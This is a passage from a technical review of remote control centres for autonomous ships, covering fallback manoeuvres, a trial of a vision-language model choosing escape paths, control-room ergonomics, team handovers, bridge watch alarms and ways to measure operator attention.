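Slowing down gives the operator ten more minutes when the hazard is a rock, but only 75 more seconds when it is another ship. An operator who needs three minutes would be in time in both cases, with 45 seconds to spare when the hazard is a ship. Stopping completely in front of another ship gives her five minutes at most, after which she depends on that ship to turn.

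Stopping may also create danger. The MUNIN project had a ship stop whenever it lost contact with the control room. Porathe argues that the ship should instead do whatever carries the least risk in its surroundings. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, it might as well continue on its course for a while. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it should check for ships coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and only then hold position or anchor. It should also broadcast a recorded message and hoist the right signals so that other crews understand what it is doing.

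The automatic shutdown on Viking Sky protected the generators from damage but endangered the ship by leaving it without propulsion off Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast with many shoals. When the crew restarted the engines, the ship was within its own length of the ground and would have run aground in about ten minutes.

In Porathe's reconstruction, the first alarm that afternoon came at 13:37 and the complete blackout at 13:58. That left 21 minutes to weigh damage to the engines against danger to the ship, which was about half an hour from sheltered water. He suggests a "defer engine shutdown" option that keeps the oil pressure and cylinder temperatures in view. With it, the crew could have chosen to defer the shutdown, though this might have wrecked the engines without getting the ship to shelter.

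A fallback state therefore has to suit the ship's location. Before departure, the company could assign one to each leg of the voyage plan, for example holding position in the open fjord, continuing slowly through a narrow channel, or making for a named anchorage in bad weather. Operators would then know what the ship will do if they do not answer. An uncrewed ship also needs enough working thrusters, power and sensors to carry out the plan, and the fault that triggered the fallback may have disabled one of them.

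Some emergencies continue after the ship has stopped. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson staged a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost link to shore on an uncrewed passenger ferry on a river. A simulated ROC operator, people playing passengers, and professional rescue services took part. Through observations and interviews, the researchers found problems with coordination, communication, situation awareness and physical access to the vessel. Holding position may give the operator time to understand a fire, but the fire keeps burning, so she should call for help before she has the full picture.

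### Letting a model choose the first move

A fixed rule such as "hold position" applies whatever the hazard is. If a ship's software has mistaken a tug and its barge for two unconnected vessels, holding position between them would leave the ship in the path of the barge. The right response depends on understanding the scene, but ordinary collision avoidance relies mainly on positions, speeds and the rules of the road.

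Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could fill this gap until the operator takes over. Such a model is an AI system that accepts pictures and text and answers in text. Their prototype, Semantic Lookout, works in these steps after an alert:

1. Software marks which parts of a forward camera image are water.
2. It draws short, straight paths ahead of the vessel and discards any that leave the water or pass too close to something that is not water.
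3. It numbers up to 15 of the remaining paths on the image. Number 0 means holding position.
4. The model describes the hazard and picks one number.
5. The vessel follows that path at 1 knot until the operator intervenes or the alert clears.

If the model returns no answer or an invalid one, the vessel holds position. The 2024 draft of the MASS Code, which the researchers used as their guide, required immediate human override and the operator's approval for changes to the voyage plan. The prototype follows this by choosing only one short move, without changing the voyage plan.

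The researchers used 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four hazards: a flag that warns of divers below, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as "keep out". The flags and people were real, while the fires and signs were added to real pictures with image-editing software. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

One test scored the models' descriptions from 0 to 1. Recognising the hazard counted for half, and explaining its implications and proposing a sensible action counted for a quarter each. Another language model scored the descriptions by comparing them with human-written answers. The best score was 0.87, from a model that took 59 seconds in its slowest setting. A faster model scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. At 12 knots, a ship would travel about 365 m during the first delay and 35 m during the second, so the small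 gain in score is hardly worth the extra time.

The models handled the diver flag much worse than their average score suggests. Of their answers about it, 64% were in the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 1% for fire. The models missed small, faint cues or mistook them for ordinary buoys. Some still advised slowing down or keeping clear, which would sound sensible to an operator even though the model had not recognised the flag.

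Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least eleven people judged the options for each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it.

| Method | Acceptable choice (95% confidence interval) | One of the best choices |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, majority of three answers | 68% (52–80%) | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% (31–60%) | 38% |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% (35–65%) | 13% |

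The model did better than the simple rules, but in about a third of the scenes it chose something that the raters as a group did not accept. The confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also picked this model and setting from about 20 combinations based on results on the same 40 scenes, so its score on new scenes would probably be somewhat lower. The simple rules are also weaker than a real collision avoidance system, which combines radar with other sensors.

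In simulated movement on the ten fire scenes, the model's choices moved the vessel an average of 3.5 m farther from the fire after a minute. Keeping the original course moved it 4.3 m closer, and holding position left the distance unchanged. One scene, with a gain of 19.5 m, accounted for more than half of the model's average gain. These distances are small because the vessel moves at 1 knot, and they don't include the effect of the 16 seconds the model typically took to answer.

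The researchers also ran the whole sequence five times on the water, using the small research vessel milliAmpère and a diver flag. Each time, the model chose a path, then the operator ashore took control and docked the vessel. The model took about 30 seconds to answer.

The transfer to the operator was gradual. The vessel's thrusters received a blend of two commands:

combined command = (1 − α) × automation + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator

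When the operator first moves the joystick, α is 0, so her command counts at half strength and the automation's at full. As α rises to 1, hers rises to full strength and the automation's falls to zero. If the link fails partway through, the vessel can return to automatic control. The blend avoids a sudden jolt, but for a short time the vessel responds to both commands, and an operator who doesn't know this may push harder than she needs to. The five operators' wish for a constant, explicit display of who has control is especially relevant during this handover.

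The trials do not show that such a system would detect a hazard. A person raised the alert in all five runs, and the researchers' check of automatic alerts was small. The hazard also has to be in the camera's view, which excludes anything behind the vessel. The researchers did not test the system at night or in rain or glare. Semantic Lookout could help with the tug and barge only if some other part of the system had already flagged the scene as unusual.

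## Room layout, missing ship cues and teamwork

A navigator on a ship's bridge can notice the deck tilting, the engine changing pitch or the lookout reaching for binoculars without looking at a screen. Mariners call much of this awareness "ship sense", and according to Zhang and colleagues it normally depends on hearing, balance and touch. An operator ashore sits in a room that doesn't move and knows only what cameras and sensors show or colleagues mention about the ship.

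### Cues that reach a navigator without a screen

These cues are useful mainly because they get a navigator's attention without her having to check for them. If the vibration changes while she is reading the chart, she feels it and looks for the cause.

| Cue on the bridge | Where it directs attention | Possible substitute ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | A heavier roll makes her look at the waves and the heading | Roll and pitch readings, or a moving seat |
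| Vibration | A new shudder makes her check the engine, the propeller or the depth | Vibration sensors, or a vibrating seat or wristband |
| Engine sound | A change of note makes her check speed and load | Microphones |
| Smell | Burning insulation sends someone to look for an electrical fault | Smoke and gas detectors |
| Wind | A gust makes her check for drift, especially near a berth | A wind sensor |
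| Wide view | Movement at the edge of her vision makes her turn her head | Panoramic cameras |
| Colleagues | A lookout's stare makes her look the same way | None on an uncrewed ship |

The engineers in Man and Persson's ferry study said they used abnormal sounds and smells to find developing faults before any reading reached its alarm threshold.

Sensors can measure most of these things, but a measurement doesn't attract attention by itself. If a ship's roll appears ashore as a number, the operator has to look at it while also keeping track of the other readings on the desk. A microphone preserves more of the original cue, because she can hear a change while looking elsewhere. With three ships, though, she would hear three engines and might not know which had changed. Playing only the selected ship's sound would solve that, but she would no longer hear changes on the other two. Software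 could instead analyse the sound from all three and, when something changes, play a short clip with the ship's name. Nobody seems to have tested this in a ROC.

Motion also influences decisions that no alarm covers. Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, interviewed navigators on two partly automated Norwegian ferries. One navigator switched to manual steering in strong wind and sailed a little north, then a little south, to reduce the roll and keep passengers from falling. Ashore, he might see the horizon tilt in the camera picture, but image-stabilising software would remove even that sign.

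### Delay and picture quality

Bokern (2025), in slides from the German Aerospace Center, reports how well two mobile networks carried remote control commands and live video. The video figures below are for two of the cameras in the test.

| Network | Average delay of control requests | Average video delay | Video packets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telekom 5G | 277–283 ms | 68 and 86 ms | 3–4% |
| Vodafone LTE | 625 ms | 90 and 131 ms | 22–24% |

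In a second trial on the LTE network, with two control-room clients connected, the link failed altogether. The networks belonged to different companies, so differences in their performance could be due to the technology, the provider's coverage, or both.

Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that delays of more than about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. If the video and control delays add together, the LTE link has a total delay of about three-quarters of a second, which leaves little margin. Overcorrection is a greater danger than the distance the ship travels during the delay, which is only 6 m per second at 12 knots. It happens when the operator sees no response to a command and repeats it, and the ship then responds to both.

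A one-second delay matters much less for a cue that only has to get the operator to look. Lost video is more serious because a broken or frozen picture can hide what she should be looking at. Park, Alsos and colleagues (2025) note more generally that fully remote operation needs supporting infrastructure as well as a well-designed interface.

The camera's resolution limits what the operator can see, even over a perfect link. Both cameras in these figures sent 720p video, which is 1,280 pixels wide. If such a camera covers 90°, each pixel spans about 4 minutes of arc, while a person with normal sight can resolve about 1. A dinghy 4 m long and a nautical mile away would then be less than two pixels wide. A lookout on the bridge could probably see that it was a boat, but the operator ashore would see a speck. A zoom camera would help once she knew where to point it, so the system still needs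 radar or a wide, sharp picture to show her where to look.

### Mariners in a prototype and in real control rooms

In the MUNIN trials, each operator supervised six simulated ships. Man and colleagues recruited four master mariners and an engineer, who had spent between 3 and 18 years at sea. After about an hour each of individual instruction and practice, the participants worked through five scenarios over two days: two engine faults, a ship that broke the collision rules, heavy weather, and a passage through a channel to an anchorage where a crew would board. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers filmed them and interviewed them after each scenario.

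The participants missed the ship's motion and engine noise. One wanted onboard cameras with sound, because "here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines". Operators also spent more time investigating a situation than dealing with it. Man and colleagues suggest sending more pictures and sound ashore, perhaps with vibrating devices, and warn against copying a ship's bridge. Their trials did not compare the prototype with a room that had sound or vibration, so they don't show whether these additions would help.

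A decade later, Man and Persson, who work for the equipment maker ABB, visited electric and hybrid ferries, ROCs, a pilotage operator, a training academy and a shore-based operation centre, mainly in the Nordic countries. They observed the work, interviewed 27 people with navigational backgrounds and 17 engineers and technical experts, and coded the transcripts and field notes for recurring themes.

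One ROC had up to 13 screens at each workstation. Navigation, power management, alarms, cameras and communication had separate displays, some of which worked differently from others. Participants said constant scanning contributed to fatigue. If an operator spends two seconds on each screen, one pass over all 13 takes 26 seconds, and the first screen may have changed by then. Some ships were also controlled from tablets, which were less precise than physical controls and gave no tactile feedback.

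Man and Persson describe their study as exploratory, and some of its findings concern work that people expect to do in future. The study gives good evidence that experienced crews value sounds and smells, but it didn't measure how often those cues reveal a fault before the sensors do. A company could find out by asking the engineers on its crewed ferries to record whether someone noticed each fault before an alarm sounded.

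### The Prometheus workstation

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have tried to restore some of the missing cues. Gusev and colleagues developed their Prometheus workstation over seven design rounds, using operator feedback, usability tests and biometric measurements. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes how the workstation grew from a single screen in a van into a cockpit with a 225° panoramic display, spatial audio and controls with touch feedback.

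Spatial audio makes a sound seem to come from a particular direction. If a boat sounds its horn to port, the operator can hear it on her left and turn to look for it on the panoramic display. The display covers 225°, which is also the minimum horizontal view that SOLAS requires from the conning position of larger ships. A navigator on a bridge can walk to the side and look astern, but the remote operator needs another camera view to see the remaining 135°.

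Operators seem to want a wide view. Zhang and colleagues report that 11 of 32 participants supported 360° cameras on board, so that they would not need to keep changing the camera angle. They also describe NTNU's sketches for autonomous ferries, which pair a 360° view from the vessel with a map that combines radar, laser scanning and the positions that other ships broadcast. This pairing makes sense because operators can identify an object on camera and judge its distance and course more easily on a map.

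The researchers tested the workstation with the small autonomous ferry milliAmpere1. Ocean Autonomy Cluster claims that the workstation substantially improved situation awareness, reduced mental load and made operation more efficient, but its article gives no number of participants, comparison condition or measurements. In the article, the cluster thanks fellow researchers for feedback and invited conference participants for taking part in evaluations, so some of the people who tried the workstation may not have been working operators. The article is publicity for the project and its partners. It is good evidence that the workstation exists and controlled a real vessel, but not of how much better operators would perform with it.

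The panorama also suits direct control of one vessel better than supervision of several. Three ships would need three panoramas, and switching one large display between them could make carryover errors more likely. A ROC might do better with one panoramic cockpit for difficult manoeuvres and simpler desks for ordinary supervision.

The NTNU team is also working on shared control, in which the system steadies the vessel while the operator keeps authority. The operator must therefore always be able to see who has control, as operators in the milliAmpère trials requested. Man and Persson heard of ferries whose automation changed mode without an alarm during a critical approach, so the crew could only react afterwards. The control status should appear in a fixed place near the camera picture, and a sound should accompany every change.

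### Arranging the room

ISO 11064, the international standard for the ergonomic design of control centres, has seven parts, which cover the design process, the arrangement of the control room and its neighbouring rooms, the room's layout, workstations, displays and controls, the environment, and evaluation. Designers who follow it analyse the operators' tasks before drawing the room and involve the operators throughout. The standard applies to control centres of every kind, so compliance does not show that a particular room helps operators notice trouble on ships.

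#### Seating

The most relevant experiments on seating come from simulated submarine control rooms. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Stanton and colleagues seated the crew in an inward-facing circle. The crew spoke less than in a traditional layout but completed more tasks, and their communication network was more cohesive. Less talk can be a good sign if people no longer have to ask for things they can see.

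A submarine crew works on one vessel, though, and its members constantly depend on each other's information. Operators in a ROC may each supervise different ships. It is safer to seat people together when their work is connected, such as the navigator and the engineer for the same ships. A full circle would also leave some operators with their backs to any wall display, so a shallow arc is probably a better compromise.

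#### The wall display

A shared display gives everyone the same picture of the fleet and lets a supervisor see at a glance which ship is in trouble. Josten reviews an experiment in which pairs of nuclear plant operators had better shared awareness when they could point and make marks on displays in real time. This supports a display that people can use together more than an expensive wall that repeats what is already on the desks. Only 5 of the 32 participants Zhang and colleagues mention asked for large displays showing all the vessels.

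Letters are comfortable to read when they span about 20 minutes of arc, or about 4 mm high on a desk screen 70 cm away and 29 mm on a wall display 5 m away. The wall display therefore suits a few facts in large type, such as each ship's state and the name of the person watching it. The desk screens must not block the wall display. If the operator's eyes are 1.2 m above the floor, and the top of her screen is 1.3 m high and 0.8 m away, the screen hides everything below about 1.8 m on that wall. Lowering the screen by 10 cm lets her see down to 1.2 m.

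#### Light and noise

Navigators keep a ship's bridge dark at night so that they can see outside. An operator who looks only at screens doesn't need a dark room, but a lamp or window behind her can cause reflections on a dark camera picture. Dimmable lights, placed where the screens don't reflect them, are a sensible choice. Brighter light tends to make people more alert at night, although it can disturb their sleep after the shift. These reasons come from general ergonomics and sleep research and don't establish the best light level for a ROC.

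Noise limits what colleagues can overhear. Ordinary speech is about 60 decibels at 1 m. In the open, it loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so at 4 m it would be about 48. A colleague at that distance could still follow most of it over 45 decibels of fan noise, but would miss a good deal at 55. Walls reflect some sound, which makes speech slightly easier to hear but also carries conversations that nobody needs. Designers can put noisy computers in another room and provide a separate space for long telephone calls. They should test alerts with the room in full use, since an empty room is quieter.

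#### The rest area

Operators have little reason to take a short break if the rest area is far away, and the distance delays their return if they are recalled. Someone who walks at 1.2 m per second needs 50 seconds to return from a room 60 m away, during which a ship at 12 knots travels about 310 m. If the room is 15 m away, the ship travels less than 80 m. The rest area should still be out of sight and hearing of the desks, or operators will keep half-watching the ships.

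Separate rooms for emergencies involve the same trade-off. In the MUNIN concept, the operator and the captain would go to a "situation handling room" for precise manoeuvres with a joystick and a projected chart. The room removes distractions, but the walk takes time, and somebody else has to take over the operator's other five ships before she leaves.

### How a team shares attention

The ferry study shows how two people on a bridge help each other. Veitch and colleagues interviewed five navigators and nine designers and researchers, and observed work on a 140 m ferry that they call Korsvika. The ferry could cross and dock automatically, and its crew used automatic docking on 50–70% of voyages. The automation had no collision avoidance, so the navigators still had to watch for small boats.

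The ferry's owner required two people on the bridge at all times. During the crossing, the captain or the mate sat at the controls while a bosun, who handled the deck work in port, served as lookout. The lookout watched the water and occasionally glanced at the captain. Before docking, the other navigator came up and the bosun went down to prepare for unloading. The captain announced that "Betty", the crew's nickname for the automatic system, was taking care of it, and the mate confirmed that he understood. Even without the announcement, anyone nearby could see the thruster handles moving by themselves.

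"Mutual monitoring", a term from studies of control rooms on urban railways, means that people do their own work while noticing what their colleagues look at, say and do. It lets one person's attention guide another's without a formal message. A ROC can easily lose it if every operator wears headphones and software commands appear on only one screen. Spoken announcements can restore part of it if they name the ship ("Therese, automatic docking on") and a colleague answers.

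The navigators described themselves as "backup" for the automation, while four of the nine designers spoke of keeping them "in the loop". A navigator who sees herself as backup may wait for something to go wrong, although the design assumes she is following everything. Korsvika's crew steered by hand at least twice per shift to keep the feel of the ship. On the other ferry, which crossed automatically on nearly every trip, one navigator had not steered by hand for a year and a half. These accounts come from a few people on crewed ferries, and the study did not measure how quickly anyone noticed a hazard.

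Josten reviewed 51 publications from 2010 to 2025 on teams in remote maritime work. He found so little direct research on remote ships that he drew on research into submarines, nuclear plants, aviation and emergency services. He screened and coded the publications himself, discussing doubtful cases with colleagues, and could not obtain 16 of the 65 reports he sought. The review is more useful for ideas about teamwork than for predicting how a ROC team will perform.

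One of these ideas is that team members' knowledge must be compatible but need not be identical. An engineer does not have to track every dinghy around Marit, but she should know who is tracking them. Studies of submarine crews in the review also found bottlenecks around the operations officer and the sonar controllers when demands were high. In a ROC, the supervisor could easily become a bottleneck if every question about every ship has to pass through her.

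In the MUNIN trials, for example, the supervisor, played by a project member, called in the captain or engineer when the operator asked for help. When an engine fault occurred, the operator soon asked for the engineer. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could manage and later admitted, "I called the captain late." The captain then had to make the final decision with no knowledge of the situation. Man and colleagues conclude that the captain became the weakest link in the team's awareness and note that there was no rule for when to ask for help.

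A ROC could set such a rule in advance, for example that the operator calls the captain whenever another vessel fails to give way by an agreed distance. The same alert could open the ship's display at the captain's desk, so he starts following the situation before anyone needs a decision. The company also has to settle who makes that decision. Man and Persson found that some navigators wanted the people on board to keep control of manoeuvring for now, while a ROC fleet engineer wanted the shore to be in charge from the start.

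### Second checks and shift handovers

A second opinion is most useful when the second person forms it independently. According to Schultze and colleagues, cited in Josten's review, groups controlled a changing system better than individuals did, and most of the gain may have come simply from combining separate judgements. If an operator asks her colleague, "That's a tug and another boat, isn't it?", he is likely to see two separate vessels too. He is more likely to notice the towline if she asks, "What do you see ahead of Therese?"

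Josten suggests that a fixed, wrong picture of this kind contributed to the 2018 collision between the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad and the tanker Sola TS. In his interpretation, the frigate's bridge team looked for information that confirmed its first assessment and failed to take in what contradicted it. Adding people to a team does not help if they all start with the same wrong assessment.

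A shift handover can spread a mistake in the same way, but it is also one of the few times when somebody looks at every ship afresh. The incoming operator should therefore look at each ship first and say what she thinks is happening. The outgoing operator should then correct her and add what the screens don't show, such as an unfinished command, a sensor that has been unreliable, or a small boat that disappeared from the radar. They should then transfer the ships one at a time, with a spoken confirmation for each, and postpone the transfer of any ship in a narrow channel.

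Overlap gives the incoming operator time to do this. On Korsvika, the captain and the mate relieved each other throughout a ten-and-a-half-hour working day, and both were on the bridge for docking. A ROC can also stagger its shifts. If three operators all change at eight o'clock, nobody in the room has seen the previous hour, but if they change 20 minutes apart, two of them have always seen at least part of it.

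Companies can test the quality of a shift handover. Some researchers in Josten's review measured how much critical information passed successfully from one teammate to another, and the amount correlated strongly with situation awareness and mission success. In a simulator, a trainer could include ten important facts in a watch and count how many the next operator knows. The correlation doesn't prove that better transfers caused the success, but a missing fact about a ship is worth correcting either way.

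### When each person assumes another is watching

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. A related problem, diffusion of responsibility, arises when each person expects someone else to act. Josten mentions reduced effort only in passing, and neither the ferry study nor the MUNIN trials measured it, so its size in a ROC is unknown.

Suppose one operator would notice 70% of the silent faults on a ship. Two operators who watch independently and just as carefully would together notice 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. If each relaxes because the other is there and notices only 45%, the pair notices 1 − 0.55 × 0.55 = 70%, the same as one careful operator. If they relax further, they do worse than one operator alone. Two people looking at the same frozen camera picture may also miss the same fault, even if both are watching carefully.

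A large wall display could make this worse, because when everyone can see a ship, nobody may take responsibility for it. Each ship should always have one named operator, with the name shown beside the ship on the wall and desk displays. A colleague who takes over during an emergency should say so aloud, and the displays should change to her name. If an operator signs off from a ship and nobody has taken over, the system should raise an alert.

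A second watcher needs a separate task. On Korsvika, the lookout watches the water while the navigator also follows the chart and radar. In a ROC, one person could supervise the ships' normal progress while another regularly compares the camera images with the software's list of nearby vessels. Each could then report things the other has not already checked.

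## Checking whether the operator is attending

A colleague can see that an operator has dozed off or has spent ten minutes on her phone. On a quiet night she may be alone in the room, so a company may want equipment that checks on her. Ships already carry a simple version, and accidents at sea show several ways it can fail.

### The bridge watch alarm

A bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) alerts the officer on watch, and then other people, if no activity by the officer resets it within a set interval. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) allows intervals of 3 to 12 minutes.

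| What happens | Time since last reset, shortest setting | Time since last reset, longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| A light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| An alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| An alarm sounds where the master or backup officer is | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| An alarm reaches other crew who can act | 5 min | 14 min |

The officer can restart the full interval with a single action, either by pressing a reset button or, if the installer has connected it, by using other equipment on the bridge. Holding the button down does not extend the interval, and the officer can reset the system only from places with a proper lookout. Only the master should be able to change the interval or switch the system off.

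A shorter interval alerts the master sooner but interrupts the officer more often. An officer who does nothing else that counts as activity has to press the button 20 times an hour at the shortest setting and 5 times at the longest. At 16 knots, a ship travels 0.9 nautical miles before the alarm alerts the master at the shortest setting, and 3.3 at the longest. The captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues said they needed about three minutes to be ready in an emergency, during which the ship would travel another 0.8 nautical miles.

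### The grounding of NCL Salten

On 22 May 2025, the container ship NCL Salten ran aground at Byneset, near Trondheim. None of the 16 people on board was hurt. Politiet (2025), the Norwegian police, charged the second officer with negligent navigation after he told them he had fallen asleep alone on watch. The ship had missed a turn in the fjord and continued straight at a reported 16 knots until it reached the lawn of a house, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025).

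The officer said that no alarm had sounded. The Norwegian Maritime Authority inspected the refloated ship and confirmed that the watch alarm had been off before and during the grounding, according to Maritime Danmark's *Flere alvorlige fejl om bord på NCL Salten*. The inspectors also found faults in the ship's safety management system, and the police looked into bridge manning and rest hours. None of these accounts explains who switched the alarm off or why.

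The official account so far comes from the police and the port inspectors, whose job was to look for offences and defects. As of April 2026, the grounding was not listed in *Current investigations*, the list kept by Norway's accident investigators, NSIA. A spokesperson for the Maritime Authority told the broadcaster NRK that the accident might never have happened with the alarm on. That is plausible, but it depends on the alarm's interval and on how far the ship was from land when the officer fell asleep.

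Someone had also switched off the watch alarm on the Kairit, whose chief officer fell asleep in his chair near the Danish coast. MSIU's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), from Malta's marine accident investigators, describes how the master came to the bridge and found him asleep while other alarms were ringing. The ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the shore. Since those alarms had not woken the officer, the most valuable stage of a watch alarm is probably the one that alerts someone else.

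### Present, active and unaware

A watch alarm can also fail to sound when it is on. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) charted why this happened on 33 vessels. On 16 of them, a motion sensor had probably picked up the watchkeeper's body movements, and on 9 the set interval had probably not run out. Some crews had deliberately covered their sensors. In one case JTSB described, a dozing master had trusted the alarm to wake him, but the sensor pointed too low and probably detected his legs moving.

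The Japan Transport Safety Board reports that the watchkeeper was sitting down in about 70% of the accidents and that almost all of the ships were on autopilot. An operator in a remote operations center also sits for most of her shift while automation steers, so a motion sensor above her chair would have the same weakness.

The bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) measures only whether someone has done something recently, although IMO's standard describes it as monitoring the officer's awareness. People can be awake and active without being aware of where the ship is going. According to Project Cargo Journal's *Priscilla grounding*, the officer on the cargo ship Priscilla was watching videos on his phone, so he did not realise that the ship was drifting off its route for about two hours before it grounded in 2018. He could have pressed a reset button every few minutes without looking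 up for long.

In December 2025, the chief mate of the cruise ship Coral Adventurer was approaching a harbour in Papua New Guinea and tried to activate a modified route on the electronic chart, which first required a safety check. The ship missed its turn a minute later, while the mate was dealing with the check. About ten minutes later, after a second missed turn and an overcorrection, it grounded on a reef. The Maritime Executive's *ATSB* (2026) reports these events from a factual summary by Australian investigators, who have not yet given causes. If the chart system had been connected to the watch alarm, the mate's work on the route would have counted as activity.

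Counting clicks to check attention in a ROC would be just as misleading, since the engineers in Han's study missed more faults on the display that required frequent clicking.

### What eye measurements show

**Gaze.** An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eyes, films the reflections, and calculates where on the screen the person is looking. It records fixations, when the eyes pause, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. In good conditions the error is about 1° or less, and 1° is 12 mm on a screen 70 cm away. That is accurate enough to tell which ship's panel an operator is looking at, but not which of two neighbouring lines of small text. Glasses, reflections and large turns of the head increase the error or interrupt the recording, and an operator at a desk with 13 screens turns their head a lot.

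An operator may not know about something she has looked at, although people usually infer that she does. She may miss it through inattentional blindness, or read a value correctly without realising that it has changed, as some of Han's engineers did. It is much safer to infer that she doesn't know about something she hasn't looked at. If she has not looked at Therese's display for ten minutes, she can't have read anything new on it, although she may have heard about a change from a colleague.

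Suppose 100 changes appear on the ships' displays. The operator looks at 90 of them but notices only 63, so she misses 37. A monitoring system that treats every look as noticing would find only the 10 changes she never looked at, or 27% of her misses.

A camera can also measure how often and how long the eyes close. One common measure, PERCLOS, is the share of time that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. In 1998, David Dinges and colleagues kept people awake for 42 hours and compared several drowsiness measures with lapses in a reaction-time test. PERCLOS followed the lapses most closely. It is a reasonable way to detect an operator who is falling asleep, but someone reading a notebook on the desk can look as if her eyes are closed. It also won't detect an operator who is wide awake but thinking about something else.

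The pupil widens with mental effort, usually by less than half a millimetre. Changes in light can alter pupil diameter by several millimetres, so switching from a dark camera picture to a white chart can completely hide the effect of mental effort. Even in the laboratory vigilance study described earlier, pupil measurements did not predict individual response times.

Raza, Kiran and colleagues (2023), in *An Eye Tracking Based Framework for Safety Improvement of Offshore Operations*, propose using eye tracking to warn drillers and onshore monitoring centre staff when attention slips. They compared one expert's eye movements with those of a group of novices in a drilling simulator and found significant differences. They take this to suggest that eye tracking can detect distraction and alertness. But the study compared levels of skill rather than attention, and because it included only one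 expert, some of the difference may have been particular to that person. To support the proposed warning, researchers would have to record the same people when they were attentive and when they were distracted.

### What brain and heart signals show

Electrodes on the scalp record small changes in voltage, a technique known as electroencephalography (EEG). Software then measures how strong the signal is in different frequency bands. Slow theta and alpha waves tend to become stronger when people are drowsy, and faster beta waves when they are alert. In 1995, Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA combined the three into an engagement index:

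engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Their system gave the participant more of the task to do by hand when the index fell, and automated more when it rose. It inferred involvement in the task from brain activity, but an operator worrying about her mortgage may produce much the same signal as one worrying about Therese. Jaw and eye movements also produce voltages that can mask the brain's. Software trained on one person's recordings usually does worse on other people, or on the same person another day, so accuracy in a laboratory is a poor guide to accuracy in a control room. Operators would also have to wear electrodes for a whole shift.

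A chest strap or wristband records the time between heartbeats. The heart tends to beat more regularly during mental effort, so less variation suggests a higher workload. Breathing, talking, coffee and posture also affect the variation, and researchers usually calculate it over several minutes. Heart signals may help compare a busy hour with a quiet one, but they are too slow and too general to show that an operator missed an alert.

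### Questions, extra tasks and ratings

Asking the operator what she knows is a more direct test. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, researchers stop a simulation at an unexpected moment and blank the screens. They ask questions such as "Which vessel is closest to Therese?" and "Will it pass ahead or astern?", and compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. The pauses in Han's study worked much the same way.

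The score is the share of correct answers, from which researchers infer how much of the situation the operator knew. A few questions give only a rough estimate. If she gets 7 out of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 40% to 89%. Guessing raises the score, and forgetting during a long series of questions lowers it. Operators who expect a question about distances may start memorising distances instead of supervising normally. SAGAT is for simulators because it requires freezing the scenario, which is impossible with a real ship.

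The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed by Frank Durso and colleagues in the 1990s, leaves the screens on and times the operator's responses. The operator first signals that she is ready for a question, and the delay before she does so indicates her workload. The time she then takes to answer indicates how well she knows the situation. An operator who knows where to find a fact quickly scores well, which suits a workstation with more information than anyone could memorise. However, a question about a vessel makes her look at that vessel. The question can therefore fill the gap in her knowledge that it reveals, so her next answer no longer shows how she would have done without the questions.

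In 2021, Endsley reviewed studies that used the two methods. She found that they predicted performance about equally well, but that SAGAT was better at detecting differences between conditions. She has a stake in SAGAT. The result also concerns experiments, so it does not show that either method would work during a real watch.

Researchers use a secondary task to measure how much attention the operator has to spare. For example, a wristband vibrates every few seconds and she presses a button in response. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task is taking more of her capacity. This inference fails if she puts the button first and neglects the ships, so researchers have to measure performance on both tasks. The vibrations could also keep her more alert on a quiet watch, which would make a dull design look better than it is.

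Workload ratings record the operator's opinion of how demanding the work is. The most widely used questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Ratings are easy to collect and can show that operators are struggling before their performance suffers. But they are a poor measure of attention, because a low rating could mean either that the display is easy to use or that the operator has stopped checking it. People also usually give the rating afterwards, when they may remember the worst few minutes best.

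### Systems that respond to inattention

An attention-aware system adapts to what the operator seems to be attending to. In a ROC, it could repeat an alert she has not responded to, move information to where she is looking, or call a colleague. The watch alarm already repeats unanswered alerts and calls a colleague, but its intervals are too long for many emergencies.

The latest safe moment to call the colleague can be worked out in the same way as the longest safe delay for an alert.

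Suppose a ship Therese is supervising is five minutes from a hazard when an alert sounds. In the earlier example, the operator and the ship together needed 175 seconds. If a colleague taking over from Therese would need the same time with the ship, leaving a 30-second margin, the system must call the colleague within 300 − 175 − 30 = 95 seconds of the alert. It might repeat the alert with the ship's name after 10 seconds, put a short message on the screen Therese is using after 20 seconds, and call the colleague after 40 seconds. The sequence should stop when she gives a command or confirms the ship's plan, not when she presses "acknowledge".

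All of this except choosing the right screen can be done without an eye tracker, and a ROC could build it into its ordinary alert system. The draft 2026 revision of the equipment standard for watch alarms also refers to the standards for bridge alert management, according to iTeh Standards' *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026).

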